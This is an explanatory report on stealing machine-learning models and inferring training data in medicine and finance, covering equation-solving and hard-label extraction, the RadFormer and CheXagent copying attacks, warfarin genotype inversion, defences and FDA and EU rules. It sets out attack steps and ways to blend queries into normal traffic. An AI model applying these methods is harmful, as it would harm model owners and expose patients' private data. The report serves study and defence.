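# Theft of AI Models and Their Training Data in Healthcare, Finance and Autonomous Vehicles

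## How models and their training data are taken, and what can stop it

Model theft is the copying of a trained machine-learning model without its owner's permission. Examples include models that look for cancer in scans, score loan applications or keep cars in their lanes. An outsider can often copy a model without breaking into any system, by sending it inputs as a customer would and recording the outputs. The same access can also expose facts about the people whose records the developers used for training. Those people lose privacy, which is a separate harm from the owner's loss.

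### What there is to steal

A trained model has an architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output, and a set of parameters, the numbers used in those calculations. During training, the developer supplies many examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come close to those answers. A simple medical risk formula may have a few dozen parameters, while ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, has about 21 million. Developers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how heavily to penalise an over-complicated model. They usually find good ones by trial and error, a process called tuning.

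A model's parameters hold the results of data collection and training in a form that anyone can run. The data is often the expensive part, because someone has to collect the records and, in medicine, specialists have to label them. Someone who copies a model by querying it avoids that cost, because the model's answers serve as labels. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes a copy as costing a fraction of the original. Secrecy also matters for fraud detectors, because a criminal with a copy can privately test transactions until one passes.

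### Copying the model, and learning about the people in its data

Model extraction means copying a model, or recovering its parameters, from its observable behaviour or from the device that runs it. The original is called the victim model, and a copy trained on its answers is called the thief model. Each input the copier sends is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries available. The victim model may return only its top answer, called a hard label ("malignant"), or it may also return a confidence score, the probability it assigns to an answer ("malignant, 0.93").

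Extraction uses the same main technique as distillation, which is training one model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) write in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that extraction and distillation differ in intent and authorisation, and that many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service. Disputes over the copying of large language models centre on whether the distillation was authorised.

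Other attacks target the training data. Membership inference tests whether a given person's record was in it, which can itself reveal something private. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on records of loan defaults, where learning that a person's record was used reveals that they defaulted. The attacker usually trains several imitation models on records of their choosing, observes how the outputs differ between records those models were trained on and records they were not, and then looks for the same difference in the target model's outputs.

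Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer unknown facts about a person or to reconstruct training examples. For instance, an attacker who knows a patient's age and prescribed dose might infer a genetic marker. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this attribute inference and reserve "model inversion" for reconstruction, in which the attacker adjusts an input step by step to maximise the model's confidence in one class. With a face-recognition model, the input gradually comes to resemble a face. Memorisation occurs when a model stores particular training records in a way that allows them to be extracted, sometimes word for word. It matters most for models that generate text or images.

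### A model recovered with three queries

Suppose a clinic runs a risk model with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The model multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and gets a score:

*z* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5

It then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). This is a logistic regression, one of the most common models in medicine and lending. The attacker knows the model's general form but not the numbers 2, −1 and 0.5.

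The squeezing step can be undone. Taking the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), a quantity called the log-odds, gives back *z*. Three queries are then enough:

| Input sent | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the log-odds equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | the constant |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | the constant plus the first weight |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | the constant plus the second weight |

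Subtracting the top row from the other two gives weights of 2.000 and −0.996. The small errors come from rounding the probabilities to three places, and using more digits would remove them. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and one constant. Each query gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 queries recover all of these values, provided that no equation is a linear combination of the others. The inputs don't have to describe a real patient. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes that meaningless inputs work just as well, because the attacker only wants the equations.

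Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues introduced this equation-solving attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They ran it on logistic models trained on public data sets and needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The cost depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two live services, Amazon and BigML. On BigML they extracted a decision tree trained on German credit data with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes. A decision tree has no smooth formula to invert, so they used each confidence score to identify the branch where an input ended up, and varied one feature at a time to find where the score changed.

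Returning only hard labels, without confidence scores, makes a model take more queries to copy but doesn't prevent copying. In the clinic example, the three queries would return "high risk", "high risk" and "low risk", which is too little to solve for the model's parameters. But the attacker can search along the line from (0, 0) to (0, 1), halving the gap each time, and after about ten queries will have located the point where the label flips, (0, 0.5), to within a thousandth. With enough such points, the attacker can reconstruct the boundary between the two labels, but not how fast the probability changes on either side of it. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to do this well, about fifty times as many as with confidence scores.

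Extracting a model can also help an attacker recover its training data. The same team tested this on a face-recognition model covering 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the model directly would have taken around 800,000 queries. Instead, they used 41,216 queries to build a close copy and ran the inversion attack on the copy, which required no further queries to the original. The resulting faces were visually indistinguishable from those the original would have yielded.

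### Why neural networks are harder

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, so the equations an attacker must solve are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues still copied a small network with 2,225 parameters, but they needed 11,125 queries to match it on more than 99.9% of tested inputs. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), equation-solving typically needs one to four queries per parameter on simple models, but for deep networks the equations become too hard to set up and solve.

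Most attacks on neural networks therefore train a thief model. The attacker gathers inputs, has the victim model label them, and adjusts the thief's parameters until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The inputs may be real data from the same field, unrelated images from the internet or, in "data-free" attacks, artificial images. Jagielski and Papernot showed in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* (2020) why this method can only approximate the victim. They ran the same training procedure twice, with the same data and architecture, and got two different networks, because the random starting values, the order of the data and small variations in the graphics processors changed the outcome.

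Exact recovery relies instead on geometry. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's output changes at a steady rate until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slope. Comparing the slopes before and after the switch reveals the weights feeding that unit, and the attacker can then go on to the next one. This works best on small networks and with detailed outputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces progress from fully connected networks in 2020 to some convolutional networks, the type used for images, in 2026. It still lists one common convolutional design as an open problem when the attacker sees only hard labels, meaning the predicted class without any scores. Depth is another obstacle in that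 setting, because some units hardly ever switch. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that catching such a switch becomes exponentially harder as layers are added. For a large deployed network, the realistic threat from queries alone is therefore an approximate copy.

### What counts as a good copy

Accuracy is the share of cases that the thief model gets right. Agreement, which researchers usually call fidelity, is how often the thief model gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Exact equivalence means the two models give the same answer on every possible input.

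One copy of a model can be more accurate than another yet agree less with the original. Suppose a victim model classifies 100 scans as benign or malignant and gets 90 right. A copy that repeats all 100 answers, including the mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% agreement. A copy that corrects six of the mistakes and makes two new ones has 94% accuracy but only 92% agreement. Jagielski and Papernot tie the choice of measure to motive. A thief who wants a free product cares about accuracy and would choose the second copy, while a thief who wants to find inputs that fool the original cares about agreement, because the copy has to fail where the original fails. A copy's accuracy means little without the victim's accuracy for comparison, a point that many papers in the field neglect.

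### Answers, explanations and the device

Information gets out through three channels. The first is the model's ordinary answers, which everything above relies on. The second is explanations. Lenders and hospitals often have to give reasons for a decision, and some systems attach a gradient, which states how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each input. For a logistic model, the gradient is the weights multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). In the clinic example, a query at (0, 0) would return a gradient of (0.470, −0.235). Dividing by 0.235 gives the weights, 2 and −1, and the probability gives the constant, so one query reveals what would otherwise take three. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, argues that "black box" is a poor description of such a system, because each reply carries a very strong signal about the hidden parameters.

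A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, such as "the loan would have been approved with £2,000 less debt". It reveals a point at or near the model's decision boundary, which an attacker who sees only decisions, without confidence scores, would otherwise have to search for.

The remaining way to steal a model is through the device it runs on. A chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions, timing and memory traffic vary with the calculation it performs, and attackers have used them to work out models' architectures and parameters. This matters for phones, payment terminals and cars, where an attacker can get hold of the device and no query limit applies.

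### The families of defence

Zhao and colleagues sort defences into detecting attacks, preventing them, proving ownership afterwards and combinations of these. The main tools are:

- Giving away less: the owner returns hard labels or rounded scores, or drops explanations where the law allows it.
- Output perturbation: the owner alters the model's answers slightly so that a copy trained on them is worse, at some cost to honest users.
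- Query limits and monitoring: the owner caps the number of queries and looks for suspicious patterns in them.
- Watermarking and fingerprinting: the owner plants or records unusual responses that will show up in a stolen copy, which helps only after the theft.
- Differential privacy: the developer adds calibrated noise, usually during training, to limit what the model can reveal about any one person.
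- Trusted execution environment: the manufacturer runs the model in a protected part of the processor whose contents the rest of the device cannot read.

Monitoring is limited because the defender usually cannot tell whether a given query is honest or hostile, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes. Adding noise to answers also has a weakness if the owner draws new noise for each one, because an attacker can repeat the same query and compare the replies.

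A training method satisfies differential privacy with limit epsilon if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the person's record barely affects the outcome. At 1 it is about 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. A smaller epsilon requires more noise, which can make the model perform worse. The guarantee covers only the people in the data, so a model can satisfy it and still be easy to copy.

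### How far to trust laboratory results

Published attacks rest on very different assumptions about the attacker. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, sorted 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by the attacker's data, the detail in the victim's outputs, and whether the thief model shared the victim's architecture. This gave 24 possible scenarios. No scenario had more than 11 papers, a quarter had none, and the team considers comparisons fair only within a scenario. A figure such as "95% agreement" is almost meaningless without these details.

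Many experiments also assume more queries than many deployed systems allow. Most used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and data-free attacks often used millions. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed systems in which the most common answer was that outsiders could not query the model at all, and some systems allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, however, so large budgets are sometimes realistic. Nearly all the papers also used small standard images of digits, clothes or everyday objects, which are very different from pathology slides.

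Older papers may also underestimate the damage a weak attacker can do. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tested 180 attack set-ups against each of three victim models. The attacker saw only the predicted label for each query (a "hard label") and could make at most 45,000 queries. One set-up, which relied entirely on artificial pictures from a public image generator, performed about as well as earlier data-free attacks with roughly a hundredth of the queries. Much of this success came from the generator's earlier training on vast numbers of photographs of ordinary things. An attacker who wants to copy a medical model may have nothing as good to start from.

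## A cancer-imaging classifier copied with 5,000 queries

Ordinary photographs work poorly for copying a medical model, but an attacker can also use the medical images that hospitals and universities publish for research. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*. They copied two diagnostic models with 5,000 queries each, seeing only the predicted labels, and reported that their best copy of a gallbladder-cancer model was more accurate than two radiologists. The copy did learn much of what the original could do, but the comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds.

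### The model and the attacker's images

The gallbladder model, RadFormer, classifies the gallbladder in an ultrasound image as normal, benign (abnormal but not cancerous) or malignant. It first finds the gallbladder in the full image, then examines that region closely and combines the two views. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) propose it as a second reader alongside a radiologist. Its dataset contains 1,255 images from 218 patients at a hospital in Chandigarh, India, with each diagnosis confirmed by biopsy.

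Raj and colleagues simulated the attack by downloading RadFormer, which its makers had put online, and treating it as a black box. They drew their queries from the 15,800 frames of 64 public ultrasound videos of gallbladders, ignoring the labels. RadFormer's makers had also published those videos. An outsider attacking a commercial product might not find public images that match its training data so well.

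### Training the copy in two stages

A hard label with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, so 5,000 of them carry at most 7,925 bits, or about one kilobyte. ResNet-50, one of the networks the team used as a thief, has about 25 million parameters. The victim's answers contain far too little information to determine all of these, so most of the information in the copy has to come from elsewhere. Some comes from earlier training on ordinary photographs. The team's method, QueryWise, gets more from the ultrasound frames that the attacker never sends to the victim.

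In the first stage, the attacker picks 5,000 frames and has the victim model label them. The attacker then trains a network called the anchor on 4,500 of these frames and uses the other 500 to check progress. The team tried picking frames at random and with k-Center, a method that works in five rounds and favours frames unlike those already chosen.

In the second stage, the attacker trains a new network, the student, on the labelled frames and the roughly 10,800 unlabelled ones together. The student becomes the thief model. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

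total loss = (0.6 × *A* + 0.4 × *B*) + (0.5 × *C* + 0.5 × *D*)

*A* is the student's error against the victim's hard labels, and *B* is the student's mismatch with the anchor's probabilities on the same frames. *C* and *D* apply to the frames the victim did not label. *C* is the student's mismatch with a third network, the teacher, and *D* is the student's mismatch with the anchor. The teacher is a slow-moving average of the student. After each batch of images, the teacher's parameters become 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the student's.

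The anchor and the teacher correct for different faults. The anchor never changes, so on its own it would keep passing the same mistakes on to the student. The teacher does change, but too slowly for one unusual batch to affect it much. Unlabelled frames count towards the loss only if the anchor is more than 95% confident about them, which keeps out its worst guesses. The team also adjusted for the victim model assigning some labels much more often than others.

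The unlabelled frames give the student practice on ultrasound images but no new information about the victim, because the anchor's guesses come from the same kilobyte of labels. The anchor's probabilities also carry more detail than a hard label, since they show how close a "benign" frame came to being classified as malignant. Raj and colleagues argue that this detail matters most when the attacker's images differ from the victim's training data, because a hard label then means little.

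The second stage improved the gallbladder copy in all five pairings that the team tried, but only by one to seven test images, which is thin evidence. The team's runs on ordinary photographs give stronger evidence because their test sets are much larger. With queries chosen at random, the second stage raised a copy's accuracy from 65.89% to 73.07% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but made no difference on photographs of bird species.

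### Did the copy beat the radiologists?

RadFormer scored 90.16% on the test images. The most accurate copy scored 77.05%. A different copy agreed with RadFormer most often (80.33%) but was only 72.95% accurate. The radiologists scored 70.00% and 68.30%.

Those two figures come from *Surpassing the Human Accuracy* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the data set. The test set has 122 images: 31 normal, 49 benign and 42 malignant. RadFormer therefore got 110 images right and the best copy got 94. The radiologists' percentages don't match any whole number of images out of 122, but they do match 84 and 82 out of 120, which suggests that the radiologists graded two fewer images.

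With only 122 images, the copy's 77.05% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 69% to 84%. For the better radiologist, the range is about 61% to 77%. If the two were equally accurate and their answers were independent, a gap at least as large as the reported one would appear about one time in five. The real uncertainty is larger because the data set has almost six images per patient. At that rate, the 122 images would come from only about 21 people. The 13-point gap between RadFormer and the copy is much harder to attribute to chance.

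The 77.05% is also the highest score among eleven copies that the team tested on the same images. Six of them scored above 70%, and the worst scored 62.30%. Choosing the best copy by its test score makes it look better than it would on new patients.

The result also depends on the question. The headline figures count a benign gallbladder mistaken for a normal one as an error, just like a missed cancer. Basu and colleagues also scored the radiologists on the simpler question of cancer or no cancer, and the same score for the two models follows from their published detection rates:

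| | Three-way accuracy | Cancers caught | Non-cancers cleared | Accuracy on cancer or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFormer | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90.00% | about 91% |
| Best copy | 77.05% | 90% | 76% | about 81% |
| Radiologist A | 70.0% | 70.7% | 87.3% | 81.6% |
| Radiologist B | 68.3% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 78.4% |

On that question, the copy matches radiologist A. It caught more cancers than either radiologist but also raised more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary follow-up. The radiologists were also at a disadvantage because they saw the images without any other information about the patient.

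A fairer comparison is with a model built honestly from the same data. When Basu and colleagues trained standard networks on the real, biopsy-confirmed labels, ResNet-50 reached 76.2% and Inception-v3 reached 77.9%. The best copy did about as well without any biopsy results, but it didn't acquire what made RadFormer better than a standard network.

The other victim was a COVID-19 classifier, and its copies did badly. Raj and colleagues trained it on POCUS, which *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) describes as lung ultrasound images and videos from different sources. The attacker queried it with images from another public collection. The victim scored 89.91% and the QueryWise copy 63.87%, slightly below the 65.97% of a copy that skipped the second stage. The percentages fit a test set of 476 images, of which 232 show healthy lungs, so always answering "healthy" would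 have scored 49%. The QueryWise copy recognised only a third of the COVID-19 images, against 83% for the victim. Its agreement with the victim, 71.22%, was the highest of the team's three copies, but it was too inaccurate to be a useful diagnostic product.

### What altering the answers achieved

Raj and colleagues also tested three forms of output perturbation. Each works on the probabilities behind the model's answer:

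- Maximum Angular Deviation (MAD) shifts the probabilities so that a thief model learning from them adjusts its parameters in as wrong a direction as possible.
- Gradient Redirection (GRAD²) pushes those adjustments in a direction that the defender has chosen.
- Adaptive Misinformation (AM) gives misleading answers only to queries that look unlike the victim's training data.

The defences require calculating how the victim's output responds to small changes, and RadFormer's design doesn't allow that. The team therefore protected a simplified version that uses only the whole-image view. The table gives the accuracy of this victim and of copies made with different ways of choosing queries. "Entropy" means choosing the images for which the thief model's predictions are least certain.

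| | No defence | MAD | AM | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
| Copy, random queries | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Copy, entropy queries | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Copy, k-Center queries | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

In five of the nine attacks, the copy was more accurate with the defence switched on. The table shows that an owner couldn't rely on any of the three defences, though it doesn't show that defences help thieves, since much of this gain is probably noise from the small test set. MAD made the victim misclassify 11 more of the 122 images. The case for AM is the strongest, since the victim misclassified only one more image, while two of the three copies got 16 and 11 fewer right.

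Hard labels create a problem for all of these defences, because changing the probabilities has no effect on an attacker who sees only the top answer, unless that answer changes too. When the query comes from a real clinic, changing the top answer can mean telling a doctor that a malignant gallbladder is benign. Ultrasound is often the only scan that patients with suspected gallbladder disease get, and Basu and colleagues note that doctors usually order no further tests if it raises no suspicion of cancer.

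AM is meant to avoid this by returning misleading predictions only for unfamiliar queries. But every image in RadFormer's data came from a single model of ultrasound machine. Legitimate images from a hospital with a different machine could look unfamiliar, and AM would then give that hospital's doctors misleading predictions.

### Why 5,000 queries look like normal use

The Chandigarh radiologists recorded at least ten images per patient. A clinic that followed the same protocol and sent every image to the model would use 5,000 queries on 500 patients, or two patients a day over a year of 250 working days. An attacker who sent queries at this rate would look like a small clinic, and an owner who capped accounts below it would lose real customers.

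No single query would give the attacker away either, because each is a real ultrasound image of a gallbladder. But taking 5,000 frames from 64 videos means sending about 78 from each, many of them nearly identical, and a monitor that grouped similar images could flag the account. The attacker could avoid this by collecting images from more people, but that would take extra work because public medical images are scarce.

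### Copying a model that writes reports

Newer medical models produce text as well as labels. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) attacked CheXagent, a model that writes the findings section of a radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. They used 1,500 queries and no medical images. A written report contains far more information than a label, which helps explain why they used fewer than the 5,000 queries needed to copy the cancer-imaging classifier.

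Sending ordinary photographs to such a model doesn't get an attacker very far. The model replies with bland, repetitive reports that rarely mention disease, so there is little to learn from them. The attack, called ADA-STEAL, gets more varied replies in this way:

1. The attacker sends 500 small photographs of everyday things, records the reports and trains a first copy on them.
2. The attacker asks a freely available language model for typical descriptions of normal and abnormal chest X-rays, and assembles new reports from them, mostly abnormal ones.
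3. The attacker uses the copy to work out how to nudge each photograph's pixels so that the copy would write one of these invented reports.
4. The attacker sends the altered photographs to the victim and trains the copy on whatever comes back, then repeats the process.

Image changes that fool the copy often fool the victim model too, because the copy was trained to imitate it. In one example, an altered photograph of a mushroom led CheXagent to report an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The attacker uses the invented reports only to steer the queries, and trains the copy on the reports the victim model returns.

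Shen and colleagues scored the copies on how well their reports matched a radiologist's in the findings they named and the relations between those findings. On 3,858 X-rays from a large public collection, CheXagent, the victim model, scored 20.7 out of 100. A general-purpose image-and-text model scored 0.7 before the attack and 15.6 after it, 75% of CheXagent's score. When the attack used plain photographs without the pixel changes, the model scored 12.5.

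One copy in the paper reached 99% of the victim's score on a smaller test set, but it started from CheXagent itself, with only the language component swapped for its ordinary, non-medical version. An outside thief wouldn't have that head start, so the 75% figure is the better guide. The victim's own score was also low, so a copy that reaches 75% of it would still write mediocre reports.

Starting from real chest X-rays gave worse copies than starting from photographs. The team attributes this to the pixel changes spoiling the X-rays, so the result doesn't mean that real medical images are useless to a thief.

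Shen and colleagues didn't test any defences. They argue that existing ones, which add noise to a classifier's probabilities, don't suit a model that writes long texts, and that medical reports have to stay truthful. They are right about altering the answers, but a system that checked whether its input was a chest X-ray before writing a report would probably reject most of the altered photographs. The same check wouldn't help against the gallbladder attack.

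### What the device rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic software as a medical device. The maker submits evidence of how well a particular version performs, such as how many cancers it catches and how many healthy patients it correctly identifies. Adding output perturbation after clearance changes that performance. A maker generally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already approved a plan that covers the change. The maker could instead submit the perturbed version from the start, but with the MAD defence it would be asking the FDA to accept a cancer detector with 80% accuracy when it has one with 89%.

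The FDA's main guidance on security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (final in 2023, revised in 2025), covers devices in general. The agency expects a submission to include a threat model, a security risk assessment, test results and a list of the device's software components. Confidentiality is one of its security objectives, but the guidance focuses on harm to patients. Copying a model by querying it doesn't change how the original works, so a maker could follow the guidance closely and still do little against extraction.

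The agency's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is more specific. It lists model stealing and model inversion among the threats that AI brings to a device, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. It also recommends that makers describe their controls against data leakage. The draft has no force unless it is finalized, and even final FDA guidance contains recommendations that makers may meet in other ways. Health privacy law protects the patients in the training data rather than the owner's model.

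Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI, including "confidentiality attacks". Model extraction fits that description, although the article doesn't name it. Article 15 also requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a provider that adds noise as a defence has to publish the lower accuracy that results.

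Those duties do not yet apply to medical software. Diagnostic software counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, and the Act originally gave such products until 2 August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, makers answer to the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whose information security requirements are more general.

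## Patients' genetic markers inferred from a drug-dosing model

Unlike copying a diagnostic model, which harms its owner, model inversion harms patients. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the attack using a formula for dosing warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. From a patient's dose and ordinary medical details, the attack correctly identified one genetic marker for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common version. The researchers also tried to block the attack with differential privacy, and found in simulations that the added noise would cause more strokes, bleeding and deaths. Both findings are sound, but most of the attack's success had little to do with whose records trained the model.

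### What the model predicts

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent strokes, for example in people with an irregular heartbeat. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too high a dose can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose varies about tenfold between patients. Doctors have usually started everyone on the same dose and adjusted it over several weeks, using a clotting measure called the INR. The INR is about 1 without the drug, and the target for most patients on warfarin is 2 to 3.

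Part of the variation in dose is genetic. Warfarin interferes with the body's recycling of vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and the gene VKORC1 affects that recycling. Each person has two copies of the gene, and the relevant spot in each copy is either G or A, so a patient's genotype is G/G, A/G or A/A. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, a review, attributes about 27% of the variation to VKORC1. Another gene, CYP2C9, affects how the body breaks the drug down and has six possible genotypes.

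The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium pooled the records of about 5,700 patients and fitted a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. The inputs are the two genotypes, age, height, weight, race and details such as other medicines. The output is the square root of the predicted weekly dose. In slides about their study, Fredrikson and colleagues show part of the formula, in which the A/A genotype lowers the output by about 1.70 compared with G/G. If a G/G patient has an output of 6, or 36 mg a week, an otherwise identical A/A patient would have an output of 4.3 and a dose of about 18.5 mg.

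### Running the model backwards

The attacker knows the patient's stable dose and some personal details, and can run the model. The attacker also knows how common each genotype is and how large the model's errors usually are, since medical studies often publish both. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker lists the possible genotypes and notes the share of patients who have each one.
2. The attacker runs the model once for each genotype, keeping the patient's other details the same.
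3. For each result, the attacker calculates how likely the model's usual error is to produce the gap between the predicted dose and the real one.
4. The attacker multiplies that likelihood by the genotype's share and picks the genotype with the highest score.

Suppose the real dose for the patient above is 16 mg a week, the three genotypes make up 36%, 34% and 30% of patients, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. A gap of *d* mg between the predicted and real doses then has a relative likelihood of e^(−*d*²/200).

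| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Likelihood of the gap | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 36 mg | 0.14 | 0.049 | 9% |
| A/G | 34% | 26 mg | 0.61 | 0.206 | 38% |
| A/A | 30% | 18.5 mg | 0.97 | 0.291 | 53% |

Knowing the dose changes the attacker's best guess from G/G to A/A, which is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

If the attacker doesn't know some of the inputs, such as the patient's other medicines, they run the model on every combination of the missing values, weight each combination by how common its values are, and add up the scores for each genotype. This treats the inputs as independent, although the A variant, for example, is much more common in East Asian populations than in most others. Fredrikson and colleagues prove that no other method using only this information makes fewer mistakes on average, but they accept that theirs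 can do badly when inputs are strongly related.

### How often the guess was right

The team trained the dosing model on 2,644 of the consortium's patients and held back another 853 for testing. The consortium had already made this data public without names, so the experiment exposed nobody. The data stood in for the many similar medical data sets that hospitals keep private.

For VKORC1, the attack was 58% accurate, compared with a 36% baseline. A model that the team trained on the consortium's genetic data to predict the genotype directly was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model was more accurate than the baseline. About 75% of patients have the same CYP2C9 genotype, so always guessing that one is hard to beat.

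The VKORC1 result is weaker than it looks. The attack was still wrong about at least 42% of patients, and the 36% baseline uses no information about the individual. Someone who knew only a patient's race could probably have beaten that baseline. The marker mostly reveals how a person responds to drugs like warfarin, which is less sensitive than a gene for an incurable disease. The method would work the same way on a more sensitive input if that input strongly affected the model's output.

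### Leak or ordinary inference?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, responded to this line of work in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. He argued that much of the attack is ordinary statistical inference, which works equally well on people outside the data. Vitaly Shmatikov, a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine-learning models, recommended the post in a 2017 lecture that also covered the warfarin attack. Experts on differential privacy made a similar argument about the US census in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). They pointed out that once research has linked smoking to cancer, anyone who learns that a man smokes can infer that his risk of cancer is higher, even if he never took part in a study.

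McSherry's claim can be tested by running the attack on patients whose records weren't used to train the model, as Fredrikson and colleagues did with the 853 patients they had held back. The attack was more accurate for the training patients than for the held-back patients, by 3 percentage points on VKORC1 and 1.5 points on CYP2C9. So about 19 of the 22 points that the attack gained on VKORC1 didn't depend on the patient being in the training data.

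Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, argue that any such attack should be measured against its success on people outside the data set. A data set can't leak the privacy of someone who isn't in it, so they count an attack as a leak only to the extent that it does better on people who are in it. They call the 3-point difference negligible and conclude that the warfarin attack isn't a vulnerability.

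They are right about most of the effect, but the 3-point difference is not zero. Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 different splits of the data and found that the training patients were, on average, easier to predict (p < 0.01). An average can also hide a few patients with unusual records who are much more exposed than the rest. To learn what makes this difference larger, Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) studied overfitting, where a model fits its training records more closely than new ones, and influence, the effect an input has on the model's output. According to *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* (2020), they found that people in the training data face the greatest risk when overfitting and influence are in balance. A linear regression with a few dozen numbers and 2,644 patients has little room to overfit. Large models that store whole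 patient records can leak far more about the people in their data.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) later tested whether such attacks beat imputation, which fills in a missing value from its usual relationship with the other values, without using the target model. On census records and Texas hospital records, imputation was more accurate than three of the attacks that used only the model's outputs, and about as accurate as the best one. On this evidence, querying the model added little to what an attacker could learn from similar data elsewhere. The paper also developed attacks that use a model's internal parameters, and these extracted more meaningful information.

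However, imputation requires data that links the hidden value to the known ones, and few people have a set of genetic records. In the warfarin case, the formula supplied that link. An insurer with a patient's prescription and no genetic data could use the formula to guess the genotype, and staying out of the study would not protect the patient. This can still be harmful, but McSherry's argument means that no protection for the training records can prevent it, because the guess relies on a true fact about warfarin.

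### What noise did to simulated patients

Since differential privacy protects only the people in the training data, it can address just the 3-point difference. Fredrikson and colleagues were aware that it doesn't explicitly protect a patient's attributes, but others had proposed it for that purpose and they wanted to see whether it would help. They tried two methods:

- The functional mechanism adds noise to the error formula that the regression minimises.
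- Private histograms produce an artificial data set from noisy counts of patients, and the team then fitted an ordinary regression to it.

They built 100 private models with each method at each of five values of epsilon, from 0.25 to 100, and ran the attack on all of them. At every epsilon, the histograms revealed more about VKORC1 than the functional mechanism did.

To find out how the noise would affect patients, the team simulated a clinical trial. It drew patients from the 853 held-back records and followed each for 90 days under three treatments. The starting dose was either the standard 10 mg a day, twice the dose predicted by the ordinary model, or twice the dose predicted by a private one. Each treatment kept its starting dose for two days, then adjusted it according to the patient's INR. The team calculated INR using a published model of how the body responds to warfarin, and estimated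 the risks from published rates of strokes, bleeding and deaths at each INR.

The results for the functional mechanism were:

| Epsilon | Most that one record can change the probability of an outcome | Attack on VKORC1 | Simulated patients, compared with the standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | no better on training patients than on outsiders | more strokes, bleeding and deaths |
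| 1 | 2.7 times | about 5 points above the baseline, and no better on training patients | more strokes, bleeding and deaths |
| 5 | about 150 times | better on training patients than on outsiders | more strokes, bleeding and deaths |
| 20 | about 485 million times | close to the attack on the ordinary model | fewer strokes and deaths, no clear change in bleeding |
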